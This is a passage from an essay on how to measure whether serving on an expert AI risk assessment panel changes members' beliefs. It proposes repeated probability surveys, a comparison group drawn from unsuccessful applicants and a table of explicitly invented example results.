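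His reading of the IPCC is also rather generous. He presents the scientists' veto as a safeguard for the summary, but in Berlin it did little to prevent deletions. He concedes that seeking consensus may exclude extreme possibilities, on which AI experts disagree most. NeurIPS also depends heavily on money from the AI industry, a further difficulty that he thinks it can manage through rules on conflicts of interest.

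### Measuring belief change inside an assessment

Surveys before and after a conference would show whether opinion among attendees had shifted, but different people might answer each time. An assessment has a fixed list of participants for a year or more, so it could survey the same people each time. An outside research team would need to hold the answers so that colleagues and employers could not see them.

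Asking people whether they changed their minds is not enough. In a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent gave answers that the researchers could only class as complicated. The team should ask for probabilities instead, and compare them later. A short questionnaire might contain:

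- a near-term factual question on which the camps differ, such as the one about METR
- the long-term question behind it, such as the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100
- a policy question, such as whether governments should license the most advanced models
- a question on a subject the assessment does not cover, to show how much answers drift for no reason

Participants would answer before seeing a draft, after dealing with the review comments, and again a year later. Each time, they would also say what they would be willing to state publicly on the same points, so that the team could tell a change in belief from a change in public position.

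The comparison group could come from unsuccessful applicants. The UN panel had more than 2,600 applicants for 40 places. To separate the effect of reading from that of arguing, the team could send the draft and the review comments to a random half of the unsuccessful applicants to read alone.

Here is how the results might look for the long-term question, with invented numbers. The team sorts everyone into camps by their first answer.

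| Group | Start | After review | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried members | 30% | 22% | 25% |
| Worried applicants | 30% | 26% | 27% |
| Sceptical members | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Sceptical applicants | 2% | 2% | 4% |

The gap between worried and sceptical members narrowed from 28 points to 21. Among the applicants, who took no part, it narrowed from 28 to 23, so five of the seven points would have gone anyway, because of events during the year or because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. The assessment accounts for the other two points, all of them on the worried side. The sceptical members moved earlier than the sceptical applicants, but a year later the two groups did not differ, so the assessment had only brought forward a change that the news would have caused.

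The 2023 adversarial collaboration would have been much easier to interpret with a third and fourth row like these. Half of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to events outside the study, and a comparison group would have shown whether people who only followed the news changed their estimates as much.

The main difficulty is the small number of people. Suppose individual answers typically change by about 10 points in either direction over the year, for all sorts of reasons. With 40 members and 40 applicants, the team would have a good chance of detecting an effect of the assessment only if it was larger than about 6 points. With 400 applicants the threshold falls to about 5, and adding more hardly lowers it further because there are still only 40 members. Splitting the members into camps would raise the threshold. The team would have to pool several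 editions, or also recruit the hundred or so experts behind the International AI Safety Report.

Percentage points also understate changes in small probabilities. A sceptic who goes from 0.1 to 1 per cent has moved less than one point but now thinks a catastrophe is ten times as likely, so the team should report ratios alongside differences. It should publish only group results, because with 40 well-known members, even a table of anonymous answers might let a reader work out who said what. Members who expected that would repeat their public positions in their private answers.
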